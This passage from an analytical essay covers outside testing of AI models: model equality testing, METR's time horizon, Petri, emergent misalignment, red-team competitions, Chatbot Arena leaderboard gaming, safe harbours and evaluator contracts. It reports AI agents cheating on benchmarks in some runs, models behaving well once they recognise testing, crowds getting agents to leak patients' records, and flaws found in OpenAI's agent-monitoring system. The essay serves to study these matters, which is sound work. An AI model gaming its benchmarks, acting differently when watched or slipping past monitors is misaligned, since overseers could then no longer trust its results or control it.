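If both sets come from the same model, all three averages should be about equal, for example 12 + 12 − 2 × 12 = 0. Suppose instead that the API's answers are more repetitive, so that they share 16 tokens with one another but only 11 with the trusted ones. The difference is then 12 + 16 − 2 × 11 = 6. (These numbers are made up; the real ones depend on the prompts.)

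Random sampling makes the difference between the two sets of answers vary even when the models are identical, so the tester needs to know how large it could be by chance. She can mix all the answers together, split them at random into two new groups, compute the difference again, and repeat this a thousand times. If the real difference is larger than 99 per cent of the shuffled ones, she concludes that the API is serving a different model, with about a 1 per cent risk of a false alarm when it isn't.

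In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test detected a typical alteration 77 per cent of the time. Gao and colleagues then checked 31 commercial services that offered four Llama models in the summer of 2024, at a cost of less than a dollar per audit. Eleven served something measurably different from Meta's weights. Perplexity's services failed every test, and its version of the smallest Llama 3 was about as far from the original as OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo.

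The method is less reliable than the headline figure suggests. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) tested it on smaller models and found that it detected quantisation less than 20 per cent of the time, and usually only about 5 per cent. Differences between the programs that companies use to run a model could also cause false alarms. Other researchers have since developed alternatives, some of which need more access. *DiFR* (2025) describes one that takes a single answer from the API for each prompt and ranks its tokens against about a hundred answers from a local copy, which requires the local copy's token probabilities.

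Testers have no trusted copy of a closed model, so they can compare the API's answers only with its earlier ones. This would reveal a silent update, but not a restriction present from the day of release, such as Fable 5's hidden restriction on AI research.

### METR's time horizon

Benchmark scores are usually percentages, which are a poor guide to what a model could do at work and stop being informative once the best models approach 100%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed measuring a model by the length of the tasks it can complete. Others had suggested the idea, but METR, where most of the authors worked, collected the data needed to apply it.

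They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest takes a person one second and the longest about 30 hours. Skilled people made more than 800 timed attempts, which took 2,529 hours in all, and the researchers estimated the time for 21 tasks that nobody had attempted. They then ran each model about eight times on every task and fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

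Here t is the time a person needs to complete the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model has a 50 per cent chance of success. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes. Models typically succeeded 80 per cent of the time on tasks four to six times shorter than their horizon. If the figure for o3 was five times, β is about 0.86, and o3 would complete 80 per cent of 22-minute tasks and 20 per cent of nine-hour ones.

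From 2019 to early 2025, the horizon doubled about every 207 days, with an error range of 166 to 240 days. Kwa and colleagues trust this rate more than any single model's horizon, because tasks that were too easy would make every model's horizon too long but have little effect on the growth rate.

The measure depends heavily on whose time sets the standard. On a small set of METR's own programming jobs, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and the models' results fitted the contractors' times. For recent models, the doubling time was about 143 days on METR's tasks but about 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming problems. That benchmark's time estimates assume an engineer who already knows the code, so they may understate how long its easier problems would take a contractor.

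METR published its data, so outsiders could check and reuse them. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) calls the measure novel but notes that a computer could score every task, and that training works best on such tasks. The trend may therefore be slower in less tidy work. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) refits the data, which by then covered 228 tasks, and recommends plotting a model's chance of success at every task length, because the 50 per cent figure alone omits most of this information.

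### Methods from inside companies

Companies invent testing methods too. In 2025 Anthropic published Petri, a tool that uses AI models to test another model. A researcher describes a scenario, an "auditor" model acts it out with the model under test over many turns, and a "judge" model scores the conversation. Sheshadri and colleagues used Petri as one of the tools in their auditing experiment. They ran its 106 standard scenarios three times each, with up to 15 turns per run, for a total of about 318 conversations per model.

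Petri is new because it automates a conversation that testers used to conduct by hand, and anyone can reuse it. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) tests the effect of giving Petri's auditor extra material. Access to a real codebase sometimes made the auditor bring out less of the bad behaviour, and records of the target's past behaviour had no convincing benefit. Two teams could therefore run Petri on the same model and get different results because they had set up the auditor differently.

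Anthropic has since automated some of the research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten known faults, such as deception and sycophancy, in small open models. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on one processor, and checked its scores on three to five benchmarks. For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved the score on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

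Twenty-eight human researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed methods for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven, and got ahead after about six hours on average. But the humans had at most eight hours each and no chance to see a result and try again, while the agents' best method was chosen from roughly 150 attempts, some of which would score well by luck. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat the result as a direct comparison.

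The agents also produced remedies rather than tests; people had chosen or built the benchmarks. The agents did not generalise well when they had only one benchmark to work with, and they cheated in 2.4 per cent of their 1,601 runs, for example by building training data that imitated the benchmark. If companies can cheaply train a model to do well on every test they know of, they will need tests that the model's trainers have never seen, and outside researchers are an obvious source.

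| Method | Who developed it | Access used | Who took it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | Non-profit and university researchers outside OpenAI | Public fine-tuning API | OpenAI repeated and extended it |
| Subliminal learning | Anthropic fellows and staff, with outsiders | OpenAI's public fine-tuning API; open weights | University groups; Anthropic staff took part from the start |
| Model equality testing | Stanford University | Answers, compared with open weights | Researchers who audit APIs |
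| Time horizon | METR, a selected evaluator | Answers from models released over six years | Forecasters and other analysts; several developers admit METR to test their models |
| Persona features | OpenAI | Activations, training data, helpful-only models | OpenAI's researchers propose it as an early warning |
| Petri | Anthropic | Conversation with the model | Anthropic and outside researchers |
| Automated alignment researchers | Anthropic, with a Berkeley researcher | Small open models; a commercial model to do the research | Anthropic tried it on an early version of Opus 4.8 |

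The four methods support premise 2, which is about finding risks that developers missed, to varying degrees. All are useful, and OpenAI thought one important enough to investigate with its own staff. Emergent misalignment was a danger in a service that OpenAI was already selling. Subliminal learning is a risk for any company that trains one model on another's output, though possibly only under particular settings. Model equality testing mostly detects problems at the companies that host models, and the time horizon measures ability without identifying faults.

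### Whether open weights or an older model would have served

Researchers could have developed all four methods on models that the public could use, and three of them on models that were older or had open weights. The Zurich team found subliminal learning in a model with 7 billion parameters, or weights, and Cloud and colleagues had tested the same one. Model equality testing requires open weights as its reference. METR could have developed the time horizon on old models, though it needed the newest ones to bring the trend up to date.

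OpenAI had withdrawn the original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so Kwa and colleagues at METR had to use the closest versions still available and rely on OpenAI's assurance that they performed equally well.

Emergent misalignment is the case in which a large commercial model probably made a difference. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models. They used 240 prompts, trained each open model twice, and counted the effect as consistent only if it was statistically significant both times. GPT-4o showed the effect clearly, but only two open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, showed it consistently. Both have more than 200 billion parameters and came out after Betley and colleagues had published. Llama-3.1-70B, which was available earlier, showed a significant effect in one of two runs.

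A team that had only Llama might therefore have missed the effect or mistaken it for noise. Other training data would have made the effect easier to find. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training on risky financial advice raised the misaligned rate of Llama-3.3-70B from zero to 40.7 per cent. That model came out two months before the original paper, but researchers tried bad advice because the insecure-code result had shown them what to look for. Open weights would have been enough for most of the later work, but probably not for the discovery.

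Even this discovery needed only a large model and permission to fine-tune it, not the newest model. Schreiber and Goldstein replicated the effect on the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which was half a year old when Betley and colleagues published.

Some of the company methods didn't need frontier models either. Chen and colleagues could presumably have used any model at Anthropic, but they ran their main experiments on open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Their methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Petri requires only the ability to converse with a model. Of the methods in the table, only OpenAI's persona features required access to the internals of a closed model, and outside researchers have done similar work on open ones. One group produced emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5-14B by adding a very small LoRA component, and reported a sudden change inside the model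 as the misalignment appeared. Rao and colleagues repeated the experiment but found that such changes did not consistently accompany misaligned behaviour.

All this seems to count against premise 3, but the evidence is biased because researchers can publish only the methods they had enough access to develop. This list therefore leaves out any method that needed access nobody would grant. Seven university-based researchers described such work in 2023, when they told Bucknall and Trager that access often determined whether they did a project. Nobody knows how many good methods have been lost this way.

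Van der Weijden and colleagues could not use GPT-4.1 to repeat the subliminal learning experiments because OpenAI's fine-tuning service was no longer available to them. They used open models instead, and warn that any differences from the original results could be due to the change of model.

OpenAI closed the self-serve version of this service to new customers in May 2026 and will stop existing customers from starting new fine-tuning jobs on 6 January 2027. On 14 January it plans to shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, along with every fine-tuned copy of them. After that, nobody outside OpenAI will be able to repeat the original emergent misalignment experiment on the same model, or run new tests on the misaligned copies, unless the company makes an exception. OpenAI says some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity to keep using an old model.

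Betley's discovery and Cloud's main experiments both depended on this fine-tuning service. In 2025, anyone with a credit card could fine-tune a leading commercial model, so Premise 3 was weaker then than it is now. A research team with a similar idea today would have to test it on open-weight models and hope the effect appears there.

Some questions can only be answered with access to a model's training data as well as its weights. Ai2 lists studies that needed both for its Olmo models, including one that checked whether a model's stated knowledge cutoff matches the information it relies on. Another used a search engine for huge text collections to investigate how models reason about drug names. Ai2 has an interest in showing that full openness matters, but these researchers did need to know what the model was trained on.

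### Compute, money and skill

Researchers with access may still lack computing power, money or skilled staff. Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024), in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, examined 650 notable models. In the early 2010s, universities produced about 65 per cent of the models that used the most computing power for their time. By the early 2020s, their share was about 10 per cent. At a leading conference in 2021, research teams with authors from industry also reported hardware five times as powerful as that of other teams. Besiroglu and colleagues attribute the gap to limited funds and a shortage of engineers who can run large clusters of processors, since doctoral students often work alone or in small groups.

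Those figures mostly describe building models, which costs far more than testing them. The cost of a new testing method varies widely, and for some methods the idea is harder to find than the money. Checking one API with model equality testing cost less than a dollar, and a university team of three studied subliminal learning using models with at most 8 billion parameters.

The time horizon was expensive to measure, mainly because of the human labor. At the $150 an hour that Anthropic paid the human researchers in its study, METR's 2,529 hours of human attempts would have cost about $380,000, excluding the cost of running the models. METR's actual rates may have been quite different, but few university departments could spend anywhere near that much on one benchmark, and free access to the newest model would not have helped them much.

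AI agents may lower some of these costs. Chen and colleagues estimate that one automated researcher costs about $4 an hour. Five of them working for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, plus processor rental for training. A small laboratory could afford that, and the agents would supply some of the engineering skill it lacks. Chen and colleagues used a commercially available model, so this kind of help depends on outside researchers being able to buy access to good models, even if they study different ones.

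Money and access can also partly substitute for each other. A group with enough computing power can fine-tune an open model with several hundred billion parameters on its own machines. Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent emergent misalignment in models of that size. A group without that much computing power has to rent it or use smaller models, where the effect may not appear. A company that offers fine-tuning through an API supplies the hardware and engineers along with the model, so closing the service hurts poorer groups most.

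Researchers tend to study the models they can obtain. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the number of papers at one leading conference that studied BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, or its close relatives more than tripled between 2019 and 2021. Qwen now has a similar role. Schreiber and Goldstein, Rao and colleagues, the Zurich team and Anthropic's automated researchers all used it. Models that are free to download therefore get a good deal of scrutiny, but much of what outsiders learn will be about Qwen. To find out whether GPT-6 Astra or Mythos shares a fault found in Qwen, they would need to run the same experiment on it.

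## Whether more testers find more

Premise 4, that many testers find things a few do not, depends on how much the testers differ as well as how many there are. Several hundred groups running similar tests on Qwen may find little more than one group would.

### Numbers and independence

If each tester has a 1 per cent chance of finding a certain flaw, the chance that at least one of n independent testers finds it is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or 9.6 per cent for ten testers and 95 per cent for 300. If all 300 try the same things, the chance is still 1 per cent. Real testers fall somewhere in between. If the 300 belong to 20 research groups, and everyone in a group tries the same things, they are equivalent to 20 independent testers, and the chance is 18 per cent.

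The 1 per cent may also be an average over very different people. Suppose a model gives dangerous medical advice in Yoruba, and one tester in a hundred reads Yoruba and would notice at once. A random sample of 300 testers would again have a 95 per cent chance of finding the flaw. Testers from a department where nobody reads Yoruba would never find it, however many took part. To find more flaws, an access programme should therefore recruit new kinds of tester before adding more of the same kind.

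Repeating prompts, like adding testers, has limits. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), if the suspected rate of a failure is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 trials without a failure would not double the odds that the true rate is only half as high.

A better testing method can provide more evidence than many repetitions of a weaker one. Kaur, who works at a security company's laboratory, gives the example of a procedure that elicits harmful behaviour from 90 per cent of dangerous models and 10 per cent of acceptable ones. If it fails once on a model, the odds that the model is acceptable rise ninefold. With a fixed set of prompts, a tester distinguishing a harm rate of one in 1,000 from one in 2,000 would need about 4,400 harmless answers to get equally strong evidence. Kaur made up these rates for illustration, but the example is a reason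 not to judge an access programme by its number of participants, since one participant with a good idea may contribute as much as thousands of repetitions.

Kaur also describes a case in which extra testers add very little. If a model recognises that someone is testing it and then follows a single policy of good behaviour, every tester's result reflects that policy, so the total information they can collect has an upper limit, however many testers there are. More testers would help here only if some tested in ways the model didn't recognise.

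### Diverse groups and able groups

A developer that will admit only ten outside testers must choose between the ten best and ten who differ more from one another. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, argued that the more varied group can do better, and people often cite the paper to support large, varied groups.

They put 2,000 points on a circle, gave each a random value between 0 and 100, and had simple programs look for high values. Each program had three jump lengths between 1 and 12. It looked ahead by each length in turn, moved if it found a higher value, and stopped when none of the three led to one. In a group, each program started where the previous one had stopped, and they took turns until none of them could find a higher value.

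Over 50 trials, the ten best programs reached an average value of 92.56, and ten random ones reached 94.53. The best programs tended to have similar jump lengths, so they got stuck in the same places. With groups of 20, the random group's lead shrank to about one point. With groups of ten and jumps of up to 20, the lead grew to 2.6 points because programs could differ in more ways.

The programs were nearly equal in ability. In one typical run, the best scored 87.3 on its own and the worst 84.3, so picking programs at random hardly weakened the group. People who test AI models probably vary much more in ability.

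Hong and Page also proved a theorem about when this happens. It has four conditions:

- every problem solver ends up with a solution at least as good as the one it started from;
- no problem solver always finds the best solution alone;
- for every solution short of the best, somebody in the population can find an improvement;
- one problem solver is better on average than all the others.

Under these conditions, there is some group size at which a random group beats an equally large group of the best performers from a bigger random draw.

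Thompson, a mathematician, showed in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem is false as stated. In her counterexample, two solutions are equally good, so a problem solver can move from one to the other without improving anything. The theorem holds if no two solutions are equally good, but she considers it trivial even then.

She explains why with six problem solvers, each assigned to one face of a die. Fifty random throws will almost certainly include all six, and by the third condition all six together always reach the best solution. The best fifty results from 10,000 throws will almost certainly be fifty copies of the single best problem solver, which sometimes fails. The first group does better because it includes every problem solver. An employer can't hire fifty copies of one applicant, so the theorem has no bearing on whom to hire.

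Thompson reran the circle experiment and got the same result as Hong and Page. But when she chose groups to be as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure, the groups did worse than the median of 200 random groups. She concluded that the experiment shows the benefit of randomness rather than diversity, and that computer scientists already knew about this benefit.

The third condition is the problem for AI testing, because it assumes that whenever the others are stuck, somebody in the population can get further. This is roughly what has to be shown for premise 4, so a theorem that assumes it can't be evidence for that premise. *The Power of Diversity over Large Solution Spaces* gives formal conditions under which two people solve a problem that neither could solve alone, but also shows that a team of any size may fail if its members aren't creative enough.

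Later work has mostly narrowed the claim. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* replicates Hong and Page's models and concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that the models give no reliable evidence of when. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* summarises earlier research in which diversity mattered more for estimating a quantity and ability mattered more for hard technical problems. AI testing involves both kinds of work. A varied group may be better at judging how a chatbot treats a distressed teenager, while three very good specialists may be better at finding out whether a model is hiding its hacking skill.

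Testers also have an easier task than the programs on the circle, because they can combine their lists. Three excellent testers who all find the same ten flaws have ten between them, while three weaker testers who find six each with no overlap have 18. So the benefit of adding testers depends on how much their findings overlap, which two teams can measure.

### Estimating what two teams missed

The fish-counting method, which ecologists call capture-recapture, turns this overlap into an estimate of the flaws that nobody has found. If one team finds n₁ flaws, another finds n₂, and m are on both lists, the estimated total is:

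total ≈ n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

If two teams found 30 and 20 flaws, for example, with 10 in common, the estimated total would be 60. Together they would have found 40 different flaws, leaving about 20 unfound. A single team can't make this estimate, because its list of 30 would look the same whether the model had 35 flaws or 3,000.

The teams must search separately, test the same version of the model, and agree on when two reports describe the same flaw. Even then the estimate tends to be too low, because both teams find the obvious flaws, especially if they have similar training.

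The error can be large. Suppose a model has 40 obvious flaws and 80 obscure ones, and each team has a 50 per cent chance of finding each obvious flaw and a 5 per cent chance of finding each obscure one. Each team would find about 24 flaws, and about ten would be on both lists. The formula gives a total of about 58. The teams would have found 38 different flaws and would think about 20 were left, when there were actually 82.

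The estimate can also be too high. If one team tests only medical advice and the other only hacking, they will find almost no flaws in common, and the formula will give a very large total. Chance can also shift the estimate considerably when the lists are short. In the first example, 7 shared flaws would have given a total of 86, and 13 would have given 46.

A developer could use this method with OpenAI's four selected evaluators if they worked separately and submitted complete lists. The method therefore supports having several independent teams, and only indirectly supports having hundreds. The wider community would help most by supplying teams whose training and methods differ from the evaluators', because those differences reduce the method's tendency to underestimate.

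### Public competitions

Thousands of people have taken part in open tests of AI models, beginning with a Generative Red Team event at DEF CON 31, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, in August 2023. About 2,200 participants tried to make eight companies' language models break their rules, holding more than 17,000 conversations across 21 kinds of task. The organisers later published the conversations for other researchers to use, though the models tested are now long out of date.

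Gray Swan AI, a security company, and UK AISI ran a larger competition from 8 March to 6 April 2025, with sponsorship from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models from eight companies. The models acted as agents with simulated tools in 44 invented settings, and participants tried to make them do things such as disclosing another patient's medical records. More than 62,000 attempts (about 3.4 per cent) succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly.

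For a month, a large crowd tested commercial models, some of them not yet released, through a website that hid the models' names. The companies evidently thought this was safe enough, at least for simulated tasks.

The organisers turned 4,700 of the successful attacks into a benchmark and ran it on 19 models. With a single attempt per task, the models broke the rules on 20 to 60 per cent of the tasks. With 10 to 100 attempts, most models broke the rules on nearly all of the tasks. The attacks also revealed weaknesses in two models that had not been in the competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini. Larger and more capable models were not consistently more resistant.

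Attacks that worked on the more resistant models often worked on others too, and models from the same company tended to share weaknesses. Some attacks worked on several tasks and models with hardly any changes. When the organisers tried one of them on three of Google's Gemini models, it worked on 45 to 58 per cent of the tasks. The 62,000 successes therefore represent a much smaller number of distinct weaknesses. The $171,800 in prizes partly rewarded the number and speed of successes, which gave participants a reason to reuse whatever worked. There were also awards for being the first to succeed.

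Every model failed on every kind of task, so the totals don't show whether 2,000 people found more than 50 would have. To find out, the organisers could draw random samples of 50, 200 and 1,000 participants from their records and count the distinct weaknesses each sample found. If 200 people found nearly as many as 1,000, the extra participants mostly found weaknesses that others had also found. A count still rising at 1,000 would be better evidence for premise 4 than the competition's headline figures.

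In August 2025, OpenAI offered $500,000 in prizes for previously unknown faults in gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model it had just released. Entrants could submit up to five faults each, and OpenAI said it would turn the confirmed ones into a public test set. Unlike participants in the Gray Swan competition, entrants had the model's weights, so they could fine-tune it and study its internals. But gpt-oss-20b was far less capable than OpenAI's best models.

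Nearly 1,000 specialists wrote the roughly 2,500 very hard questions in Humanity's Last Exam, which the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI published in 2025. The questions covered subjects from classics to chemistry, and the organisers discarded any that leading models could already answer. Few institutions employ experts in so many fields, so having many contributors clearly helped, but it did not guarantee quality. FutureHouse, a research non-profit, later estimated that published evidence contradicted the answers to about 29 per cent of the chemistry and biology questions it examined.

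In these exercises, participants mostly supplied individual examples, such as a successful attack or a hard question, and a small team of organisers turned them into something others could reuse. The organisers usually chose the tasks and the scoring too. Participants in the Gray Swan competition who thought it measured the wrong thing could not win a prize for measuring something else. OpenAI's contest gave entrants more freedom by letting them choose which kind of fault to look for.

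New testing methods in the stricter sense of reusable procedures have come from small teams that chose their own questions, such as the three people at Stanford who developed model equality testing. Crowds support premise 4 on coverage, because they try more things in more subjects. A developer who wants more new methods would probably do better to let a hundred small groups run their own experiments than to invite 10,000 people to a competition.

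### The Chatbot Arena

The Chatbot Arena uses a method designed by a few people to collect judgements from a very large crowd. A visitor types a prompt, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. According to LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, an early version of its rules, the site opened in May 2023 and later collected more than 800,000 votes on over 90 models. It began as an academic project, and companies soon advertised their places on its leaderboard.

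The Arena turns votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that also ranks players in sports and games:

chance that voters prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) ÷ 400))

A lead of 100 points means that voters prefer a model's answer about 64 per cent of the time, and a lead of 17 points means about 52 per cent. The rating model adjusts for each opponent's strength, but it assumes that the scores come from a fair sample of results.

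*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) challenged that assumption. Singh and colleagues analysed two million of these contests between 243 models from 42 providers, and found that some companies tested many unnamed versions of a model but published a score only for the one they released. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4, and Google tested ten between January and March 2025. Singh and colleagues saw no unnamed versions from academic laboratories, and think only certain providers knew they could test this way.

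Testing many versions and keeping the best raises the score even if the versions are identical. Suppose a model's true score is 1,200 and chance typically moves the measured score up or down by about ten points. A provider that enters 27 copies should expect the highest to score about 1,220. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one of their own models to the real leaderboard, and the copies scored 1,052 and 1,069. The difference is within the margin of error, but four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

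They also simulated the advantage, but the paper is inconsistent about its size. One passage gives a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, and another gives about 50 points from testing 20. The effect is clearly positive, because the highest of several noisy scores is on average too high.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena said that the paper contained several incorrect claims. It replied that all providers may test several versions, and that the bias "vanishes rapidly" as new votes arrive after release. The Decoder reported that LMArena also disputed that entering several versions automatically gives a provider an advantage.

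The Arena is right that new votes shrink an advantage that came from luck. If a model gained 20 points by luck over 2,000 votes, another 2,000 votes would cut the excess to about ten points, and another 18,000 would cut it to about two. But new votes can't remove an advantage that comes from learning what voters like. A company that tries 27 different versions can see which style of answer wins and release the version that uses it, and later voters will prefer it too.

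Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick on the Arena that it had customised to appeal to human voters, and that differed from the version people could download. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI models, the Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised. The Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's contests, added the downloadable version and changed its rules. Willison was disappointed with the Arena's later reply to Singh and colleagues because it avoided the point that companies could quietly withdraw their weaker scores, from which the public could have learned something about how well those companies build models.

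Access to the crowd's data was unequal too. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2 per cent of it and OpenAI 20.4 per cent, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7 per cent. On some days a Google or OpenAI model appeared in as many as 34 per cent of the Arena's contests, about ten times the highest figure for a model from Ai2. The site had also almost entirely stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, though it officially listed only 47 as retired.

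This data is valuable for training. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70 per cent, the model's win rate on a related benchmark rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, but its gains on other tasks were small. Members of the public supplied the votes for free, and companies that received more of the data could use it to move up the leaderboard without making their models better in general.

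Arena has since tightened some of its rules. According to its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, providers can still test several versions before release and see the results privately, but Arena marks a released model's score as preliminary until enough new votes come in. Arena states that, under a policy updated in April 2026, a provider that wants a score published before release must also publicly promise to make the model available within two weeks of the score.

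Singh and several of the other researchers work for Cohere, which sells AI models and competes on the leaderboard, so they had an interest in the outcome. They began investigating after noticing that the Arena was showing one of their models less often than its commercial rivals, and they learned about the private testing when they asked the organisers why. Anyone could have analysed the public voting records, but only a company with models on the site could enter two identical copies of a model and compare their scores.

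## Independence: legal protection, publication and money

Singh and colleagues published their criticism of the Arena, which later changed some of its rules. Premise 5 is that outside testers of AI models can also publish what they find and get somebody to act on it. A tester with excellent access can still fail to do this, for instance if only the developer reads her report.

A tester's independence depends on who chooses her, who pays her, who controls what she publishes, and what happens to her if her findings are unwelcome. A university researcher with an ordinary account decides for herself to test a model, is paid by her university and can publish what she likes, but the model's developer can close her account. An evaluator invited by the developer faces less risk from an automatic ban but may not be invited again.

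Control over publication matters even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose evaluators test ten models and find serious faults in four. If the developers block those four reports, the public sees only the other six, all accurate and reassuring.

### Safe harbours

*A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming*, by Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, reviewed the policies of seven companies in March 2024, when researchers published the open letter asking for safe harbours. The terms of six of them (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta and Midjourney) often prohibited the research needed to find a model's weaknesses. A company could suspend a researcher's account or sue her. It often published little about how it enforced its rules, and offered no formal way to appeal. A researcher who didn't expect a lawsuit still had a reason to avoid such tests if she needed the same account for other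 work.

Some companies already protected outsiders who looked for security holes, but only for traditional problems, such as breaking into somebody's account, and not for biased or dangerous answers from a model. Meta and Anthropic also reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Cohere allowed adversarial attacks on its API if the researcher disclosed the results properly, though it made no explicit legal promise. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "academic model safety research" after seeing an early draft of the proposal.

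Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies make two promises. One is a legal safe harbour, in which a company agrees not to sue people for good-faith research. In the United States, the main legal threats to such research are the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a law against hacking, and section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. When The New York Times sued OpenAI, the company alleged that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

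Under a technical safe harbour, the company also agrees not to suspend or throttle the researcher's account. This is harder to arrange because researchers and attackers looking for jailbreaks may send exactly the same prompts. Longpre and colleagues suggest having independent third parties help review research in advance, or at least review suspensions when researchers complain. Both promises would cover only people who obey the law and follow the company's disclosure policy. The company or a court would judge that afterwards, so a researcher without advance approval would still be taking a risk.

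Safe harbours are easy for developers to offer because they involve no new access. For the same reason, they do little for people who want to test the newest models. A promise not to ban accounts was no use in April 2026 to a researcher who couldn't get an account for Claude Mythos Preview, and it would not have let researchers test Fable 5 without its safeguards in June.

Some researchers also tried to change the law. The US Copyright Office considers requests for exemptions from section 1201 every three years, and in the 2024 round it received one for research on bias and other faults in generative AI. The government refused it that October. The Office had concluded that the obstacles researchers described came mainly from companies' control over accounts and terms of use, rather than from the ban on bypassing technical locks. If that is right, the exemption would not have prevented account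 suspensions, and the technical safe harbour is the more useful of the two promises.

### Reporting a flaw

A researcher who has permission to test still needs somewhere to send the results. Longpre and others returned to this in 2025 with *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which borrows from the way the software industry handles security holes. The scheme works roughly as follows:

1. The researcher tests the model under published rules of engagement, so she knows beforehand what counts as good faith.
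2. She fills in a standard report that identifies the system, describes the flaw and explains how to reproduce it.
3. She sends the report to the developer's disclosure programme, which accepts many kinds of flaw and protects her from legal action.
4. The developer tries to reproduce the flaw and decides how urgent it is.
5. A shared system passes the report to other companies and organisations that the flaw may affect.

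The last step is the largest change from current practice. In the Gray Swan competition, attacks that worked on one company's model often worked on another's, so a report sent to only one company can leave the others exposed. Without a shared system, the researcher would have to contact each company separately and follow its rules.

In July 2026, Anthropic opened a programme that invites security researchers to submit new jailbreaks for Fable 5. It is a narrow version of steps 3 and 4. It would not cover a psychologist's finding that the model encouraged delusions, because that is a flaw but not a jailbreak. It also leaves Anthropic to decide whether to fix anything, though it does give the researcher a clear record that Anthropic knew about the problem.

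### Contracts and redactions

Evaluators chosen by a developer have permission to test, but they usually have to sign a contract. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR (2026) signed a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published post. METR stated this at the top of the post.

Approval of this kind need not change the findings. Lucas Sato, who works at METR, said it had removed from its earlier report on GPT-5 some details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. Sato said that these removals did not affect the conclusions or the tone, and thought such a review reasonable for a post that was never meant as formal oversight. METR likewise stated in its risk report on four companies that, except where noted, the redacted information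 had not been important to its conclusions. Readers cannot verify these statements, but they know that information was redacted.

Another agreement that summer let METR disclose even less. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI to look for weaknesses in the system that monitors its AI agents, and they found several. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary that OpenAI had the right to redact. The evaluators could not independently disclose redactions, though they said they expected more openness in future.

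Two years of such contracts led to an argument in the autumn of 2026. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company and said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman of OpenAI promised similar access, and his company endorsed "editorial independence". But as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict editorial control in negotiations with evaluators, according to unnamed sources quoted in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. One proposal was for company employees to watch the evaluators work.

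Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their own methods and conclusions, while it kept the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it was asking only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports. It also said that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

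Companies reasonably fear that confidential information will reach their competitors, since the same evaluators often work for several of them. But the information a company most wants to protect may also be the evidence a reader needs. If an evaluator concludes that a training method taught a model to deceive, and the company redacts the description of the method, other scientists can't check the conclusion or look for the same problem elsewhere.

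AEF-1, a standard from a group of evaluation organisations called the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in outside evaluations. But Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what evaluators working inside a company should see or how they should report it. Each company has therefore negotiated its own terms.

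### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

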